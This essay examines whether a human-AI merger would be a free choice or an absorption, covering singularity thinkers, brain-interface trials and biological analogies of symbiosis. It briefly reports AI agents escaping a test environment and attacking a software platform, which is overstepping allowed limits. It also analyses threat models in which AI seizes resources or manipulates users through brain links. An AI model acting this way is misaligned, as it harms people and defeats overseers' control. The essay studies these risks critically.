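# Whether a merger of humanity with AI would be a free choice or an absorption, and who would set its terms

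## What a merger of humanity and AI would involve

A merger of humanity and artificial intelligence (AI) is a lasting integration of the two in which neither functions as before without the other. Nothing today plainly fits this definition. The idea comes from technologists who expect machines to outthink people within decades and believe humans can come through that change by joining the machines. They imagine this happening through devices in the brain, minds that run on computers, or a dependence on AI so deep that nobody could undo it. People in Silicon Valley call the prospect "the Merge". In *The Merge*, Vance describes it as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, and he applies the phrase to a man whose brain implant lets him move a cursor on a screen.

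Most of the vocabulary is older than the devices. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) built on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine". The usual word is now superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. The singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. Good added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of that proviso is now called alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves intend or value.

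One proposed means of merging is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. Another is uploading, which means running a person's mind as software, by copying the brain or replacing it piece by piece.

Not everyone uses "singularity" in the sense given here. In July 2026, shortly after AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, both declared that the singularity had begun. Altman means a gradual change that starts while people are still in charge and daily life looks normal. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasts this with the older sense of a sharp break, and reports an objection from Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group that the agents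 were still working on a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. The disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about what the word means.

### From partnership to singularity

The proposal began modestly with *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), which took its title from biology. In symbiosis, two species depend on each other. The fig tree cannot reproduce without a certain insect, whose larva feeds inside the tree's ovary. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted people and computers to work in a similarly close union, at a time when a person might wait a week for a computer to answer a question. He had kept a log of his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, which included finding data, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He thought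 a machine could take over that work, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years".

Licklider placed this partnership between two arrangements that he did not count as symbiosis. In one, a person directs everything and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. In the other, engineers try to automate a whole system but fall short, and the human operators who fill the gaps are there "more to help than to be helped". He did not explain what would keep a partnership from sliding into the second arrangement as machines improved, though he expected them to improve that far. To avoid a quarrel with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. The first well-known case for human-computer symbiosis therefore presented it as a productive interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that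 machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. Licklider wrote that the fifteen might be 10 or 500.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Only the first relies on machines built apart from humans. He called the routes through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it was probably easier to achieve than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of development in humans. For example, he wanted chess tournaments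 open to teams of humans and computers, and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer than building a mind from scratch, but he reported that he could not show this. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified person. His remaining argument was that amplification might give people more options.

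Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, has put dates on the merger. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the singularity in 2045 and forecast that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps the date and describes the steps leading to it. He predicts that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell it from a human in written conversation. During the 2030s, people would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. By 2045, they would have extended their minds "many millions-fold".

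Kurzweil's two figures measure different things, so the change from a billion to millions is not a lowered forecast, as readers often assume. The billion compares the machine intelligence created in one year with the intelligence of the entire human species, while the millions describe how far human minds extend beyond their biological capacity. Kurzweil also changed what he means by "singularity". In 2005 he called the merging of people with their technology a precursor and reserved the word for the later point at which unenhanced humans can no longer follow technical progress. In 2024 he used it for the merger itself.

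Kurzweil's evidence is a long trend in the price of computing. He estimates that a dollar in 2024 bought about 11,200 times as much computation as in 2005, after inflation. He explains the trend by what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. The research group AI Impacts has asked why a billionfold total should mark the date, when the changes Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would already be profound. The trend also covers only the cost of calculation, while a merger needs a way into the brain as well, which does not get cheaper merely because chips do. Kurzweil relied on robots the size of blood cells, or nanobots, to provide that access, and in 2005 he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s.

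### Five forms of merger

Advocates use one word for arrangements that differ in what they join and in how far anyone could undo them.

| Form | What it joins | What leaving would take |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on external AI | A person's skills and decisions with a system outside the body | Ceasing to use it, and relearning what has lapsed |
| Brain interface | Nerve cells with a device, and through it with software | Switching the device off, or surgery to remove it |
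| Gradual replacement | The living brain with artificial parts that take over its functions | Original tissue that can still do the work |
| Uploading | A mind with the computer that runs it | A surviving brain; if the scan destroys it, there is no way back |
| Joined minds | Many people, with or without AI, in one thinking system | A division of memories and aims that no longer have one owner |

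Reliance needs no surgery, and it is the form of merger Licklider had in mind. His list of requirements covers shared computers, better memory, programming languages and display equipment. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design proposal for AI in virtual and augmented reality, traces a line from Licklider to the "extended mind" thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They argued in 1998 that a tool outside the head can be literally part of a person's thinking. If they are right, some merging with tools began long ago, when people started using notebooks.

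Ordinary reliance on AI only half meets the definition of a merger. A clerk who can no longer write a letter without a chatbot has changed, but the chatbot would run as before if she resigned. Working closely with AI also does not guarantee better results. Licklider predicted that the partnership would outperform a human working alone. Piumsomboon cites a large 2024 meta-analysis that applied a harder test and found that teams of humans and AI often fail to beat whichever of the two is better alone. He also cites research linking heavy use of satellite navigation to weaker spatial memory. People may therefore find it hard to leave an arrangement that never performed better than its stronger member alone.

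Musk and Altman are both working towards brain interfaces, Musk through Neuralink and Altman through a newer company, Merge Labs, and each presents a closer link with AI as good for humanity. Kurzweil also wants an interface, but he sees it as a stage. He reasons that biological intelligence has a fixed capacity while nonbiological intelligence keeps doubling, so once the two work together, the artificial share must come to predominate. This would not require removing any brain tissue. He expects that in the 2030s the nonbiological part of a mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, in which case the brain would supply less than a tenth of one percent of the mind's total capacity. Such gradual replacement has no obvious moment at which a person decides to be replaced.

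Uploading also appears in Kurzweil's 2005 forecasts. Billions of nanobots in the capillaries would scan the brain from inside, and engineers would store the result as a back-up that they could later run on faster hardware. A back-up can exist while the original person is still alive, so uploading, unlike interfaces, may produce two candidates for being the same person.

The idea of joined minds is most closely associated with Vinge. He suggested that office networks should treat a working group as a "combination organism", and he imagined an Internet that wakes up along with its users. He wrote that after the singularity, people might copy and merge pieces of ego, and a self might grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He thought this world matched many of humanity's happiest dreams but, from another angle, looked much like the worst case he had described.

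Evidence about one form of merger does not apply to another. A paralyzed man's satisfaction with his implant is a reason to think well of implants that move cursors, but it has almost no bearing on whether an uploaded copy of him would be the same person.

### Brain interfaces in late 2026

The implants now in trials rely on the brain's ability to issue movement commands even after a spinal cord injury has blocked their route to the muscles. When a paralyzed person tries to move a hand, cells in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, still fire. Electrodes beside those cells pick up the pulses, a chip transmits them, and a machine-learning model trained on that person's patterns predicts which way the cursor should go. The method predates Neuralink. According to Bigganchinta, a Bengali science magazine, US regulators cleared human trials of BrainGate, a system with 100 electrodes,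 in 2004. Four paralyzed people took part, and one of the early participants drove a motorized wheelchair, read e-mail and played video games by thought.

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident had left paralyzed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. The company reported 12 people with implants in September 2025, 21 participants at the end of January 2026, and more than 30 on 25 November 2026. It also announced on that last date that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late stage at which a company gathers evidence for an application to sell a device. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports the permission. Neuralink claims that the trial is the first of its kind in the United States. The number of patients has grown, but far more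 slowly than Musk forecast in July 2024, when he predicted about a thousand by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

The implant gives its recipients valuable but narrow abilities. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own publications, reports that several participants have conveyed choices at 8 to 10 bits per second, the range for an able-bodied person using a mouse, and that one has exceeded it. It also reports that some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, and that one has fed himself with a robotic arm. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the implant does not cure paralysis or restore movement, sensation or natural speech. No regulator has approved it for general use.

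Other teams' implants do similar work. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes people with paralysis who are testing control of cursors and robotic arms, and systems that decode speech, in some cases at home. In Neuralink's own speech trial, VOICE, one participant has come closest so far to having his brain joined with a commercial AI. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that he used the implant to phone his wife in a synthetic voice and to give orders to an agent running on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, which then carried out tasks on a computer. The software also detected when he meant to speak, which had previously required a physical button. Neuralink has tried these prototypes with only one person and has released no figures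 for their accuracy or reliability. The link to Grok is also indirect, since software decodes a command and passes it to the agent, which receives much what it would have received from a keyboard.

Money has also gone to companies that want to avoid surgery on brain tissue. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), published on 15 January, announced that the company was joining the first funding round of a laboratory whose long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Altman co-founded the laboratory in a personal capacity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites two press reports of the sum, one of $252 million and one of $250 million. Merge Labs intends to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information with methods such as ultrasound that reach deep into the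 brain from outside the tissue. OpenAI expects AI to interpret the user's intent from the resulting weak and noisy signals. This is a research plan, and neither source mentions anyone who has used the technology.

In September 2026 Subsense, a four-year-old company in Palo Alto, named Kurzweil its product and vision advisor. Oreskovic (2026) explains in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the user would inhale charged nanoparticles, which magnetic coils in a cap would steer to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense has raised $27 million. It was experimenting on mice, and the cap shown at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Of the projects in the news, this one is the closest to the nanobots that Kurzweil expected by the end of the decade.

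All of this is still very far from joining a mind with an AI. Neuralink's implants transmit participants' intentions but send nothing back to the brain, so participants see and hear the results as anyone else would. The company's device for writing images into the visual cortex has never been implanted in a person. Doctors have for decades treated conditions such as Parkinson's disease with implants that stimulate the brain, but those deliver pulses of current, not knowledge or thoughts. Data rates are also low. Vinge wrote in 1993 that 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million. Neuralink's best results are near 10, though its measure counts correct choices on a screen and his counted raw capacity. No one can yet share a memory with a machine or hand part of their reasoning to one inside their head, and the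 trials aren't designed to attempt either.

### Four questions inside one word

People combine several questions when they ask whether merging would be good, and Arbaugh's case is simple enough to show them separately. He chose the operation after a friend told him about the trial, and his one worry was how a failure would affect his mother. He has benefited from it, since he plays chess and video games again and has gone back to studying. He is still the same person and still runs his own life. But he never fully controlled the conditions. Some weeks after the surgery, part of the implant's wiring pulled back from his brain, and he regained control of his cursor because Neuralink's engineers rewrote their algorithms.

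Those are four separate questions: whether the people who merge chose to, whether they are better off, whether they still exist and decide anything afterwards, and who controls the terms. The terms are the rules on who may join, leave, alter, inspect, own and profit from the merged system. For Arbaugh, the first three questions have easy answers. In more radical forms of merger, the answer to one doesn't settle the others. A government could impose an interface that benefited its users, people could volunteer for one that harmed them, and an upload might flourish while the person who paid for it was dead. Vinge raised the same difficulty about any mind that grows without limit, asking what fellow-feeling the later being could have for the one it started as.

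A merger can therefore be both freely chosen and an absorption. Absorption is a merger after which the human side cannot leave and no longer has interests of its own that steer the whole. Someone could choose that freely, well informed and under no pressure, but we could not infer from her choice what would be left of her afterwards or who had set the rules. Vinge meant his computer-run working groups for practical teams and warned against using them in politics, where the automation would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

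## The argument that merging is humanity's best option

Most advocates of merging expect people to share the world with AI much smarter than themselves, and they think joining it would go better than any alternative. No single text contains the whole argument, but Sam Altman, Elon Musk, a policy writer and a philosopher have each supplied part of it.

### The case for merging

Altman made the most direct case in *The Merge* (2017), a blog post that predates Vance's article of the same name. He expected people to build superhuman AI unless they destroyed themselves first. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, since only one can be. He therefore called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and hoped for "one team" whose members all care about each other. He also considered another outcome, in which humans serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital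 intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

Altman has since softened his wording. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported, and in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools that augment people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasts the May 2026 statement with the 2017 post, and Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* claims that his idea of utopia would mean the end of the human species. Both readings are a little unfair, since Altman treats replacement in the post as the alternative to a successful merge. But he also wrote in the post of humans designing their own "descendants", and he didn't explain how much of present-day humanity a successful merge would keep.

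Musk's argument is about bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry per second. In interviews for Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why article *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, he complained that a person using a phone sends information with two slow thumbs. He argued that an AI would find people too slow to talk to and would carry on without them, and that the more separate it was, the more likely it would be to turn on them. With a fast enough link, he thought, the AI would feel like a third layer of the person's own mind, alongside the limbic system, which handles drives and emotions, and the cortex, which plans. Without the link, he thought people would be left behind like house cats. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said humans must merge with AI to overcome the "existential threat" it poses.

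Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, bases his case on complexity rather than conflict. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, he expects everyone to have an AI assistant soon, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, and later a company of a thousand. He thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up with what these systems produce. He compares this to writing, which made long chains of reasoning possible by letting people look at their own thoughts. The AI would gain too, because much of what people know is tacit (they can use it but cannot spell it out), and a closer link might give machines access to it.

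In a 2010 paper on the singularity, David Chalmers, one of the two philosophers behind the extended-mind thesis, described four possible places for humans in a world with superintelligent AI: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Extinction is plainly against our interests. In isolation, people and AI would have little or no contact, perhaps because one of them lived in a virtual world. Chalmers likened this to a culture that blinds itself to progress elsewhere. In inferiority, people would live alongside AI as lesser beings. He suspected this was unworkable because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster, and he thought it would threaten the significance of human lives even if the AI valued human happiness above everything. That left integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, though he added that matching the machines in the long run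 would probably mean giving up the biological brain entirely. This argument concerned human self-interest, and he thought the moral reasoning about whether to enhance humans or create an objectively better species could go either way.

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. People will build AI that far exceeds them, and nobody can prevent it for long.
2. If that AI stays separate from people, the two will come into conflict, and people will lose.
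3. Even without a conflict, living apart from AI or beneath it would be worse for people than joining it.
4. Merging ends the division between people and AI, so no separate rival remains.
5. People can merge deeply enough before separate AI becomes too powerful.
6. The AI in a merger would pursue the aims of the people it had joined.

It follows that merging is humanity's best option. Advocates seldom state the sixth premise, but without it, joining an AI might be no better than losing to one. Musk and Altman both have companies that could profit if people accept the conclusion, but that doesn't make the premises false.

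### Is superhuman AI coming anyway?

Altman thinks nobody can stop AI because he believes any scientific advance that physics allows will eventually happen. Ball makes the practical argument that because software costs nothing to copy, a hard limit would require governments to use force anywhere in the world, put every AI data center under one global institution, or destroy them all. Musk told Urban in 2015 that he thought "we shouldn't build it". Two years later, he had decided that his warnings had no effect and that he would have to help develop AI in a good way.

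These are mostly judgments about politics, and they leave the date open. Even if a technology is bound to arrive, it could take ten years or sixty, and people's chance of merging in time depends heavily on which. Altman ended his post by asking for worldwide coordination on the merge, but governments capable of that could probably also agree to develop AI more slowly. The premise is reasonable as a forecast without a date, but it doesn't show that people must hurry.

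### Must separate minds come into conflict?

Altman's remark about two species is hard to dispute if both want a position that only one can hold, because at least one will be disappointed. But he gave no reason to think that an AI would want to dominate. Humans got their ambitions from evolution, and an AI that came about differently might not share them.

A better version of the premise doesn't depend on such ambition. Chalmers pointed out that people and machines might compete for space and energy. He thought that if an AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we would have no reason to expect humans to survive in the long run. Urban similarly argues that humans harm other animals mostly because the animals happen to be in the way of what humans are doing.

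People and AIs might trade instead. Economists have long known that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 circuits or clean 50 solar panels, while a person can design one circuit or clean ten panels. The AI gives up two circuits for each panel it cleans, while the person gives up only a tenth of a circuit. If the AI gives her one circuit for each panel she cleans, both gain.

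The calculation shows that trading beats leaving each other alone, but not that it beats taking. If the land and power that keep the person alive could run a machine that cleans 50 panels an hour, an AI that cared only about circuits would do better to seize them. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that it matters more for AI systems to be law-abiding than to share our values, and a law-abiding AI would not seize anything. Chalmers worried that a much more powerful AI with different values would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than our laws protect ants.

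Conflict is therefore a serious danger if a powerful AI is indifferent to people, but not if it respects their lives and property. People could survive alongside the second kind of AI without merging.

It is harder to say whether they would also live well. Chalmers disliked the idea of living as an inferior, but Musk immediately followed his remark about house cats by saying that a house cat's life would be "a good outcome". Most people today are nowhere near the frontier of knowledge, and that doesn't make their lives seem pointless to them. The four options also don't exclude one another, since some people could merge while others lived apart.

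A fair comparison must also consider mergers that fail, rather than only setting a successful merger beside a miserable separation. FAI's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a think-tank commentary, likens Altman's single team to the Borg, the cyborg collective in *Star Trek* that assimilates everyone it meets. It also warns that people debating the merge overlook mergers that fuse several persons into one. Someone might prefer a merger with equal standing to life as a pet, but still prefer life as a pet to being absorbed.

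### The AIs outside the merger

Altman's team would have no rivals only if it included every powerful AI. Joining a million people to a million AI systems would leave all other AI systems unmerged. Anyone who could build a merged system could also build one without a person, and would often have a reason to, because waiting for a human slows a system down.

Musk hopes for billions of "human-AI symbiotes" who would decide about the future together, though his version doesn't require everyone to be on one team. He told Urban that a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a serious problem, but that there would be no problem if everyone came from Superman's planet. On this view, hostile AI could still exist, but merged people would be numerous and powerful enough to hold it in check.

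For that to work, a merged person must be roughly a match for an AI without a human part. The blogger Scott Alexander denies this in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), citing chess, where human partners soon stopped adding anything to the programs. Defense must also be about as easy as attack. Spreading power widely increases the number of possible attackers, which is dangerous if one attacker can do damage that a million defenders cannot repair.

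Merged people might fight each other as well. Humans already belong to a single species and still wage war. Altman's team would be peaceful because its members cared about one another, but connecting a brain to a computer doesn't make a person care about others. A treaty against powerful unmerged AI would remove some of the danger whether or not anyone merged.

### Would the interface arrive in time?

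Musk told Urban that superintelligence should not come too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface, and he had passed over genetics as too slow because a human takes twenty years to grow up. He estimated that interfaces for people without disabilities were 8 to 10 years away, between 2025 and 2027, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for disabled users. But Ramez Naam, whom Urban also consulted, thought it might be 50 years before people began installing interfaces for non-medical reasons.

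Critics doubted the plan from the start. An article in MIT Technology Review that year objected that only "a dotted line" connected the crude brain recordings of the time with the interface Musk described. It also mentioned Facebook's promise of a skullcap that would, within two years, transmit sentences from the brain at 100 words a minute, a device Facebook never delivered.

Implants have made real progress since then, nearly all of it in restoring abilities lost to illness or injury. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports on a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Over two years of daily use without researchers present, his implant turned his attempts to speak into words with 99 percent accuracy, and he works full time. The implant is a great gain for him, but it gives him an ability that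 healthy people already have.

Neuralink is also a long way from the speeds Musk has in mind. In August 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said the link might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years, about 100,000 times what its best users manage now. Silverman notes that the announcement of the company's pivotal trial gave neither the trial's size nor its length.

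Use by healthy people is further off. Neuralink intends to begin giving them implants by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, which also reports that Altman has said he would not have anything implanted in his own head. His company, Merge Labs, said in a statement quoted in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) that it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

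AI developers speak of much shorter periods. In July 2026, Altman said that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about "the next thing" after superintelligent AI (Fortune, 2026). Even Kurzweil expects machines to match people before people connect their brains to the cloud. Altman may be wrong about how close superintelligence is, but to arrive before it, brain interfaces would have to spread from a few dozen disabled volunteers to much of humanity and advance from moving cursors to sharing thought.

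Alexander concludes that humans and AI will not merge "by default". He argues that people have never merged with their tools, although surgeons could implant swords and guns in their arms if anyone wanted that. An interface would not amount to a merger either, since a calculator inside the head is not much better than one in the hand. Real merging would mean rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still yours. By the time anyone could do this, AI would have surpassed human-machine combinations. A few rich eccentrics might merge anyway and end up "slightly less far behind" than everyone else.

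His point about tools is too sweeping. People accept an implant when it does something no outside device can, as the speech implant shows. Ball would also say that writing changed the human mind without surgery. The point about speed is harder to answer. Urban raised a similar worry with Musk, that a computer would still think vastly faster than a person with a whole-brain interface. Musk conceded that a faster link would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". His reply gives a reason to prefer a fast link to a slow one, but it doesn't show that any link we could build would be fast enough.

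Ball suggests a different way to meet the deadline. He thinks the merge may need only devices worn outside the body, such as the earphones and headsets that already alter what their users hear and see. Sensors on the scalp pick up a poor signal, but AI is good at interpreting poor signals. Altman went further and said in 2017 that the merge had already begun, with phones and social media. If they are right, people have plenty of time to merge, but only because this kind of merger is much shallower. A person wearing earphones is still separate from a superintelligence in a data center, which has no more reason to spare her than it had before.

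AI might also speed up work on interfaces. OpenAI has said that it will help Merge Labs with AI models for science, and Chalmers allowed that people might enhance themselves after superintelligence arrived, with help from AI designed to value human enhancement. This could make a late merger possible, but people would first have to live through the arrival of a separate superintelligence, which is the danger that merging was supposed to avoid.

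### Does merging solve alignment?

Hudson (2017), replying to Altman's post, observed that the merge "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". If a superintelligence wants to bring people along, it is already aligned in the respect that matters most for their survival, and they have less need to merge for safety. If it doesn't, they can't force it to. So if superintelligence arrives before people merge with AI, merging may be good to do with an aligned AI, but it won't make an AI aligned.

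The best reply is that the AI need never have been separate from us. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Strad, a recent graduate new to the subject, offers the intuition that if an AI were part of us, its motives would be tied to ours more strongly than programming could tie them. Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give a person full control of it. An analogy from Musk might explain how the motives would be tied. The cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, yet it spends most of its effort trying to keep the limbic system happy. An AI layer might serve both in the same way, with the human as the "source of will".

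The analogy is weak on the point the argument most depends on, which is whether the person and the AI would share motives. A person's cortex and limbic system grew from one embryo, evolved together, and die together. An AI gets its aims from training that took place elsewhere, it can run without the person, and its makers can change it. Connecting a person to an AI lets information pass between them, but it doesn't give them the same motives.

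Musk's favorite example also counts against him. He remarked that people devote enormous mental effort to sex, mostly with no thought of having children. Evolution produced the drive because it led to offspring, but people now use their cortex to satisfy it without having any. An AI that worked to keep someone's limbic system happy could likewise produce the feeling and neglect everything the feeling was for. Chalmers warned of a superintelligence that ensures our values are fulfilled by changing them, and an AI that could write signals to the brain would be well placed to do that.

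Altman's evidence that the merge has begun supports the same conclusion. He said that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms on his phone, and that they pursue the goals their creators give them. By his account, then, the closer connection shifted his behavior towards the goals of the software's makers without making the software adopt his.

A faster link could still solve part of the problem, because even an AI that wants to serve people has to find out what they want. Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that for a machine exchanging terabits per second, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". He said faster human output would help align AI with humanity's collective will. Ball suggests that a system with enough access to brain data might express a user's wishes better than the user could. Both ideas assume that the AI is trying to help, and an AI with other aims could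 use the same access to manipulate the user.

Chalmers described a route that better avoids Hudson's objection. Researchers could make the superintelligence out of a person rather than attach an AI to one, either by enhancing a living brain or by running a copy of one and improving it. Such a mind would start with human values. But Chalmers thought it entirely possible that other kinds of AI research would reach superintelligence first, and in 2026 they are far ahead. He also saw no guarantee that any system's values would survive repeated rounds of improvement. And the starting values would be those of a particular person, and Vinge thought an amplified person might be more dangerous than a machine.

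### What follows if the premises hold

Someone who accepts the forecast of superhuman AI and the fear of conflict could just as well conclude that people should build AI more slowly, or work on aligning it while it is separate. The case for merging in particular also requires that people can merge in time and that the AI in the merger would be on their side. What we know in 2026 counts against people merging in time, for any merger deep enough to matter. There is little reason to think the AI would be on their side, except on the route that starts from a human mind, which is also the least advanced route. Even if both requirements were met, the danger from AIs outside the merger would remain.

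Even if every premise is true, it follows only that people who merge can expect to do better than people who don't. They might still do badly, and those who refuse might not have tolerable lives. Worse alternatives also strengthen the case for merging while making the choice less free. Ball regards merging as a personal decision and a matter of basic liberty, and he hopes people will be able to opt out for medical, religious or family reasons. He says that whether they will be able to is his biggest worry in the subject, because those who merge are likely to outcompete those who don't, and he doubts that markets alone would leave anyone the choice.

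## How symbiosis differs from exploitation and absorption

Advocates from Licklider to Musk have called the union of people and machines a symbiosis. *We're only human after all*, a critique of research that calls itself human-centered, cites AI researchers who propose a "symbiosis of human and artificial intelligence" to improve people's abilities. All of them mean a partnership that benefits both sides, but the biological term doesn't imply mutual benefit.

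### Closeness and benefit

Symbiosis means that two different kinds of entity live in close association, whether or not both benefit. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* (Zachar and Boza, 2020) treats closeness and benefit as separate dimensions, so either can change without the other. A symbiosis is mutualism if both partners are better off than they would have been without it, and parasitism if one gains at the other's expense. A pair can switch between the two. For example, algae that live inside a host and feed it by day may take more than they produce in the dark.

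Codependent partners each need the other to function, but this does not show that either has gained. Some plasmids, small loops of DNA inside bacteria, carry genes for a poison and its antidote. The antidote breaks down sooner than the poison, so a bacterium that loses the plasmid dies. The bacterium needs the plasmid only for protection from the plasmid's own poison. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, mention such plasmids as a case of enforced dependence. They also report the term "addictive symbiosis" for partners that cannot separate although one or both do no better than before they met.

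### How a bacterium became part of a cell

Mitochondria supply most of the usable energy in the cells of animals, plants and fungi. They descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another microbe, probably an archaeon (a single-celled organism from a separate branch of life). Nobody knows how it got in. It may have infected its host, or the host may have swallowed it and failed to digest it. Zachar and Boza warn against assuming that the two cooperated from the start just because they work together now. They think the relationship more likely began as exploitation, though they concede that there is no direct evidence for any of the scenarios.

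Over a very long time, many of the bacterium's genes moved to the host's nucleus, and the host moved its energy production from its own outer membrane into the bacterium. Each then lacked something only the other could supply, and neither could go back. The bacterium also lost other genes outright. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) calls this a "complexity drain", in which natural selection, once it acts on the larger cell, tends to remove parts from the smaller one inside. The mitochondrion kept only a remnant of its genome and depends on the nucleus for nearly everything else.

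The origin of mitochondria is the standard example of a successful merger, but one partner lost its independence, and biologists still disagree about whether either was better off. On the usual view, the host gained an enormous boost in energy, which made complex life possible. Lynch and colleagues doubt this, because mitochondria now seem to have arrived after many of the cell's complex features, and because cells that have them are worse at producing new biomass. Zachar and Boza remark that one could describe modern cells as exploiting their mitochondria.

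### A rule that would make people and AI one unit

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, asks whether people and AI could merge in a comparable way. A transition in individuality occurs when things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger thing that natural selection acts on as a whole, as when single cells gave rise to animals. Biologists call such a transition "egalitarian" when the partners are unrelated, regardless of how they fare in the union.

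Natural selection needs individuals that differ, differences that affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring that resemble their parents. People meet these conditions, and although AI devices have no offspring, Rainey points out that they need none of their own. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents onto the device they give their child. The child would then inherit a pairing of person and AI that resembled the parents' pairing. Some kinds of pairing would leave more children than others and become more common in the next generation, so selection would be acting on the pair even though nobody had put AI into human bodies or genes. Families already do something similar when they hand down a phone with its apps and subscriptions.

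Rainey calls this kind of outside arrangement a scaffold. Evenly spaced reeds in a pond can serve as one. Mats of bacteria grow around separate reeds, and when one mat dies, cells from another colonize the empty reed. The mats in effect have offspring before they have evolved any means of reproducing. Rainey expects that continued selection on human-AI pairs would make people more dependent on their devices, until the pairing no longer needed the law.

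Two of his collaborators demonstrated a scaffold in an experiment with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differ only in whether they glow red or green. They filled 60 wells of a plastic plate with equal mixtures of the two, which look yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow, threw out the rest, and started two new wells from each one they kept, using about 100 cells per new well. After 35 rounds the wells were still yellow. In a control experiment they chose the 30 wells at random, and the green cells took over every time because they grow faster.

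The result shows that selection among groups can overpower selection within them. It doesn't show that the two strains came to depend on each other, which mathematical models predict. A group can also succeed without benefiting all its members. The mixture lasted at the expense of the faster-growing green cells, which would have multiplied more if nobody had been selecting for yellow.

The 35 rounds took 70 days. Thirty-five human generations would take most of a thousand years, and few devices last ten. Today's AI also changes mainly through updates that a company sends to all its users, which would overwrite whatever parents had handed down and leave different families with much the same AI. Rainey argues that AI differs from older tools such as hammers because it learns from its user and responds at once, which could make dependence grow quickly. That is plausible, but people can become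 dependent within a lifetime without natural selection.

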